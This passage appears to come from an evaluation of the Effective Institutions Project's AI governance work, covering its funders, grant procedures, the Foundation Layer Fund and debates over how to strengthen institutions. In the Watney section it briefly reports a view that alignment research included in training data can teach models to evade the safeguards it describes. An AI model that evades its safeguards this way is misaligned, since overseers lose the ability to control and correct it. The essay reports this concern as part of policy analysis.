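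The change in procedure mattered as much as the loss of staff. Under the old system, proposals passed up through committees of increasingly senior officials until they reached the cabinet secretaries. An official told Axios that this "bottom-to-the-top approach" was going away. For example, Trump announced his decision to end sanctions on Syria first, and the departments then carried it out. The unit EIP proposed would have depended on the old system, because it was meant to warn presidents about dangers they had not asked about.

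Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* that the White House began hiring for the NSC again later in 2025. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, put the staff at about 110 at the end of Trump's first term (Bowman and Ordoñez, 2025). The NSC has therefore grown, shrunk and started to grow again within about five years, much as the reader from AI governance would have predicted.

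Moss's advice to build general capacity has held up better than the plan for a unit. Many career staff went back to their home agencies, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, and they took their knowledge with them. EIP's emphasis on appointments also looks sound. In April 2026 Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of large AI companies about the security of their models, but neither of the directives on AI security that followed gave Vance's office a formal task, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. For someone trying to influence policy that spring, knowing Vance's advisers would have been more useful than knowing which offices had formal responsibilities.

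### The rules in 2026

The EU is further along than the United States in regulating AI. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though in September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries were still calling for mandatory testing before release, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). Trump began his second term by ordering officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI, but took a more cautious line in June 2026 with an order on AI security and a national security memorandum, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). In September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions, according to *The AI “owners”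 are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). It therefore matters a good deal whether directors understand AI safety.

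## Funders and the case for a wider governance effort

Open Philanthropy was on the short list for the 2022 ranking, but only in the lowest of three tiers, and the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) never profiled it. A reader of the EIP study asked whether Open Philanthropy and FTX should have counted as particularly influential. Moss doubted that either would have reached the top 13, though he was less sure about FTX. He thought there was not much room to improve either funder's decisions, and that funders are generally at least one step removed from the most important decisions.

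Yet EIP went on to do much of its AI work through funders. This is consistent with the ranking if a funder is a means of reaching other institutions. The ranking measured how much the world would gain if an institution itself made better decisions. A foundation may score poorly on that and still pay for the people who brief Congress or test a company's models. The drawback of working through a funder is its distance from the final decision. The plan can fail if the donor doesn't take the advice, the grantee doesn't do the work, or the institution doesn't respond.

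Moss's remark about room for improvement was also about two funders close to effective altruism. EIP has since courted large mainstream donors, many of whom presumably know less about AI and could learn more from advice. But Moss has modest expectations of how far the very rich can be influenced. In a forum discussion of a scheme for scoring billionaires, he took the optimistic side, yet put the chance that the scheme would produce even some incremental movement at around 5%.

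He also argued that preventing global catastrophes could appeal to donors who care little about the far future. In another comment, he reported that in EIP's rough calculations it was "tough to beat" even over ten years, for anyone comfortable acting on very uncertain averages. He suggested that global health is reputed to be the best near-term cause partly because a respected charity evaluator looks only at causes with highly developed evidence. EIP's comparison did not include animal welfare.

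### The AI programme

EIP wants companies, governments and international bodies to prepare for a full range of possible AI futures, and to leave society enough time to agree on how to use the technology. It expects that much of the law that will govern AI for decades will take shape within a few years. Founders Pledge describes several ways EIP works towards its goals. EIP brings together rival factions in AI policy to build coalitions behind reforms they can all accept, and puts major laboratories in touch with safety researchers. It publishes reports, some by credible insiders, that argue for changes to institutions, and commissions studies of how particular agencies could respond better to AI. It also teaches funders about the field and recommends grants for them to make.

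EIP ran a workshop with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group, to help AI funders clarify their strategies. The participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. EIP also agreed to run six sessions for donors with Forward Global, an organisation for philanthropists, and commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect US AI policy for the rest of the decade. It had already published a funder's guide to AI governance in September 2023, according to InfluenceWatch's *Effective Institutions Project (EIP)*.

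Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $400,000 over two years for EIP's fundraising, philanthropic advice, research and outreach on AI governance. Such a grant is appealing because it could influence much larger sums. If the workshop's participants had $200 million between them, and EIP's advice moved 1% of it from useless projects to good ones, that would be $2 million, or five times the grant. But EIP reports only who came to the workshop and how much they planned to give, and doesn't mention any grant that changed as a result, so the participants may have given exactly as they had planned.

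EIP also has support from outside effective altruism. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, best known for conservation and children's health, gave it $300,000 in 2022, according to InfluenceWatch. Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* lists two more grants of $150,000 each, in 2024 for a project called Revitalizing American Governance and in 2025 for general support. The three grants total $600,000, more than the Open Philanthropy grant, although Packard classed the later two under democracy and governance, not AI.

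Packard has since joined Humanity AI, a much larger effort. AP reported that ten foundations launched the coalition in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years to reducing wealthy developers' influence over AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* lists Packard, Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla among the members. These foundations come to AI from work on the arts, inequality and open technology. If they rarely talk to the funders worried about extinction, an adviser whom both groups trust could be valuable. Founders Pledge believes that EIP is the only organisation trying to fill this role.

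### How EIP chose grants

The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) launched its first grant fund, the EIP Innovation Fund, as a pilot at the end of 2022. By then it had found nearly 200 opportunities and completed preliminary evaluations of 45. It had asked other funders for proposals, consulted advisers and grant databases, and looked for promising people during its research on particular institutions. It did not invite open applications, because it was still building its systems and feared making commitments it couldn't keep.

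EIP's one firm requirement was that a project eventually lead an important institution to act differently. Among projects that met this requirement, EIP favoured those that would matter enormously if they worked and that had a clear account of how they would work. Its example was an industry in which every company would benefit from restraint but none wants to go first. A weak proposal would fund fellowships for academics to publish articles about the problem. A stronger one would bring the companies together and try to get them to sign an agreement, using a negotiating method that had worked in other high-stakes talks.

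Each project that passed the first screening got a written evaluation of its strategy, its risks and what a grant would add, often after an interview. The most promising projects then got a rough cost-benefit estimate from the specific-strategy model, which includes accidental harm, unlike the model used for the ranking. EIP meant to use the estimates mainly to test its own reasoning, and it might reject a high-scoring project if the risk of harm was serious.

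EIP also asked whether its money would make a difference. A good organisation that other donors were likely to fund anyway could be a poor choice, so the fund leaned towards newer, smaller and more obscure groups. It aimed for roughly equal numbers of grants inside effective altruism, near it and outside it. It reasoned that established organisations often have long relationships with the relevant institutions, while effective altruists may bring fresh expertise.

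This procedure is stricter than much of the field's. Critics of AI safety philanthropy complain that its grantmakers judge most governance proposals informally, without written criteria, and have little experience of mainstream foundations, which Moss does have. But EIP by default lets grantees decide how public they want to be, and some prefer secrecy. That may protect sensitive work, but outsiders can't easily compare the fund's predictions with its results.

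### The Foundation Layer

Tyler John, EIP's senior AI programme officer, manages the newer Foundation Layer Fund, which has different priorities. The fund carries out *The Foundation Layer*, a strategy for philanthropy during the transition to artificial general intelligence. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Tyler John*, he wrote a doctoral dissertation in political philosophy and institutional design, and previously led grants on emerging technology at Longview, which advises large donors. The strategy is John's work at EIP, not a statement of Moss's own view.

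Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* sets out five areas for grants:

- alignment science, so that AI reliably follows instructions
- technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to verify compliance with international treaties
- defences against pandemics that AI helps to cause
- work against the concentration of power, including model audits, human oversight of advanced AI, AI tools for social coordination and the design of economic mechanisms
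- talent and infrastructure for the other four

None of the five is an institution. Unlike the system-centred 2022 study, the Foundation Layer starts with one issue, AI, and several tools. Donors may find this easier to act on, since they can fund a laboratory to develop a way of verifying treaties, but their money cannot get the Politburo to accept it.

Many of the institutions on the 2022 list still matter because they would have to use the work the fund pays for. Alignment methods reduce risk only if companies such as OpenAI and Google adopt them, and audits need access to a company's models. Verifying a treaty requires the American and Chinese governments to sign one. Pandemics counted for little in the existential-risk ranking, but John's strategy makes pandemic defence a separate area because AI could help cause pandemics.

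John's Foundation Layer Fund seems to have become the main channel for outside donors to the Effective Institutions Project (EIP). EIP was still inviting donations to its Innovation Fund in July 2025, but by March 2026 its donation page listed only core costs and the Foundation Layer Fund. EIP still described itself then as a global observatory of key institutions that passes opportunities to trusted partners.

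### Why more institutions might matter

Founders Pledge also supports EIP because, it argues, cheaper computing and leaked models make more institutions matter for AI. As long as only a few companies can run a powerful system, their safety rules cover nearly everyone who uses it. Once anyone can download and alter a similar system, those rules no longer constrain users, and more depends on the governments, businesses and security agencies that must deal with the consequences. This is already a practical concern, since in 2026 the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months.

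This argument comes from Founders Pledge. EIP doesn't make it in its statement to donors on the same page, and Moss's forum comments on AI policy are much narrower. In one, he asked another writer how a proposal to slow AI down in general differed in practice from a proposal to pause it.

The argument seems to conflict with EIP's finding that a few institutions hold most of the opportunity. In the 2022 model, the top ten had about 70% of the potential reduction in existential risk and the other 31 had about 30%. Suppose that cheaper AI doubles the potential of each of the 31 but doesn't change that of the top ten. The top ten's share then falls to 70 ÷ 130, or about 54%. An average top-ten institution would still offer 3.6 times as much as an average institution among the other 31, down from about seven times.

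If instead the 31 stay the same and 31 similar institutions join them, the top ten's share again falls to 54%, but each of the ten still offers about seven times as much as a typical institution outside the group. So even if many more institutions come to matter, someone who can influence only one should probably still choose from the top ten.

Even if AI doesn't spread at all, the case for distributing effort more widely would be stronger if the top institutions were already crowded. A second $100 million at OpenAI, beyond the sum in EIP's model, would presumably achieve less than the first, and at some point a neglected regulator would become the better choice.

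Public oversight bodies look neglected by this standard. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, pointed to reports that Meta had offered one AI researcher a pay package of €190 million. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute each have a smaller annual budget. CAISI's is about $10 million. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* likewise says that governments have too few resources and that philanthropists must step in where governments and companies fall short. It recommends both EIP and LawAI, so its advice and LawAI's are not fully independent.

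### Research, political will or stronger institutions

Advocates disagree about what this wider effort should fund. Some who work with European ministries argued in 2026 that the field produces too much research and undervalues work the public never sees, such as private memos, introductions and suggested wording for official documents. In one case, advocates got a question about protecting whistleblowers added to a reporting framework for AI developers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the framework for the G7. They say that in France two or three advisers to ministers can matter more than the whole parliament, because the main AI law comes from the EU and the executive carries it out.

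EIP had some sympathy with this view as early as 2022, when it gave paying academics to write articles as an example of a weak proposal. But private influence is hard to check, because critics don't see the bad advice an adviser gives a minister. Where only a few officials matter, one clumsy group can spoil access for everyone else. Advisers who want to be invited back also have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. And they can lose their access after an election, as many of the National Security Council's staff did.

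Others say that governments already have enough reasonable proposals and that the bottleneck is the political will to act on them. The campaign group ControlAI has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers in the hope that they and the public will press ministers to act. This approach suits Britain better than France, because British ministers come from parliament and depend on it.

The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Someone can think that political will is missing and that a quiet conversation with a minister is the best way to create it. The camps disagree mainly about whether leaders act because trusted advisers persuade them or because voters and legislators leave them little choice. Supporters of private work admit that public pressure may have helped them gain some of their access to leaders.

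Caleb Watney heads public policy at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), where he is building a team to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with powerful AI. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he doubts that anyone can write the right rules in advance. He notes that two or three years ago, safety researchers mostly wanted models to learn from alignment research during training, but the emerging view is that this material can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A government that had made the old advice compulsory would now need to reverse it. Watney therefore wants institutions that can notice such changes, have the authority to act, and can correct their mistakes.

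His examples include a Congress with enough expertise to oversee the executive's own use of AI, independent auditors, and a body that investigates AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. He also wants an observatory that would spend heavily on computing to test how dangerous the strongest models can be under controlled conditions. Several of these bodies don't exist yet, and the 2022 method could rank only existing institutions. This is a limitation because founding a new institution may sometimes be easier than reforming an old one. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* includes a call for people to found such institutions.

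Watney expects long quiet periods followed by sudden bursts of lawmaking, like those after the Sputnik launch and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Watney's view, reformers should use the quiet periods to draft laws, train people and build relationships across parties, so that a new government keeps the institutions it inherits. Moss similarly advises building general capacity before an opportunity appears.

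EIP and Watney differ over what makes an institution good. EIP wanted institutions to broaden their goals as well as achieve them. Watney wants institutions to be "wise", meaning they have sound judgement and know the limits of their knowledge, and "capable", meaning they achieve what they set out to do. Neither quality guarantees that an institution serves people outside its own country or constituency, so his plan faces the old objection that better decisions also help institutions with bad aims. His answer is partly democratic, as he leaves conflicts over values to politics and wants stronger checks on the executive.

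Watney's best example also supports those who worry about political will. He estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to carry out its part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, more than eight times the budget LawAI reports. He sees essentially no downside to funding it properly, and blames the shortfall on inertia, competing priorities and low public interest. More research would do little to fix those problems. But his case for starting early still stands, because an agency would need time to hire experts and build tests once politicians became interested.

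Watney's claim that money is no longer the main constraint may be his most awkward one for EIP. He expects a new wave of American philanthropy large enough to fund perhaps thousands of projects, and thinks people with the judgement to choose and run them will be in short supply. If he is right, EIP's work helping donors choose well becomes more useful, and its work recruiting new donors becomes less so.

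### Ties to the AI industry

Some of the new money will come from the AI companies, which strengthens an older criticism that effective altruism is too close to the industry it wants to restrain. Open Philanthropy's former seat on OpenAI's board is the obvious example. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht warned that employees of these companies were about to become very rich as their employers went public. He wrote that most of them think the US government has handled AI poorly. He believes AI safety money could save American AI politics but won't on its present course.

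The criticism applies to EIP's method. In the 2022 model, the team assumed that organisations socially distant from effective altruism would be harder to influence, so it rated closer institutions more favourably. Having friends inside a company makes it easier for reformers to get a hearing, but the company can also influence them, and those who depend on its goodwill may stop proposing changes it would hate. A model that includes only the first effect will overrate the companies where reformers have the most friends.

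Donors raise a similar problem. An adviser whose clients hold AI shares may hesitate to recommend a campaign that would lower their value, even if nobody asks the adviser to hold back. Watney's plan has this problem too, since his proposed reserve of technical experts would move engineers from the leading laboratories into government and back. Government needs their knowledge, but an official who expects to return to a laboratory has a reason not to offend it.

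EIP is less exposed than a group that depends on one circle of donors, because Packard's money, the fund's balance between effective altruist and other grantees, and the effort to bring rival factions together give it contacts who would object if it became a voice for the companies. These protections work best when people can see any grounds for objection. EIP could keep a grantee's sensitive plans private and still disclose which of its donors and advisers have a financial stake in AI companies.
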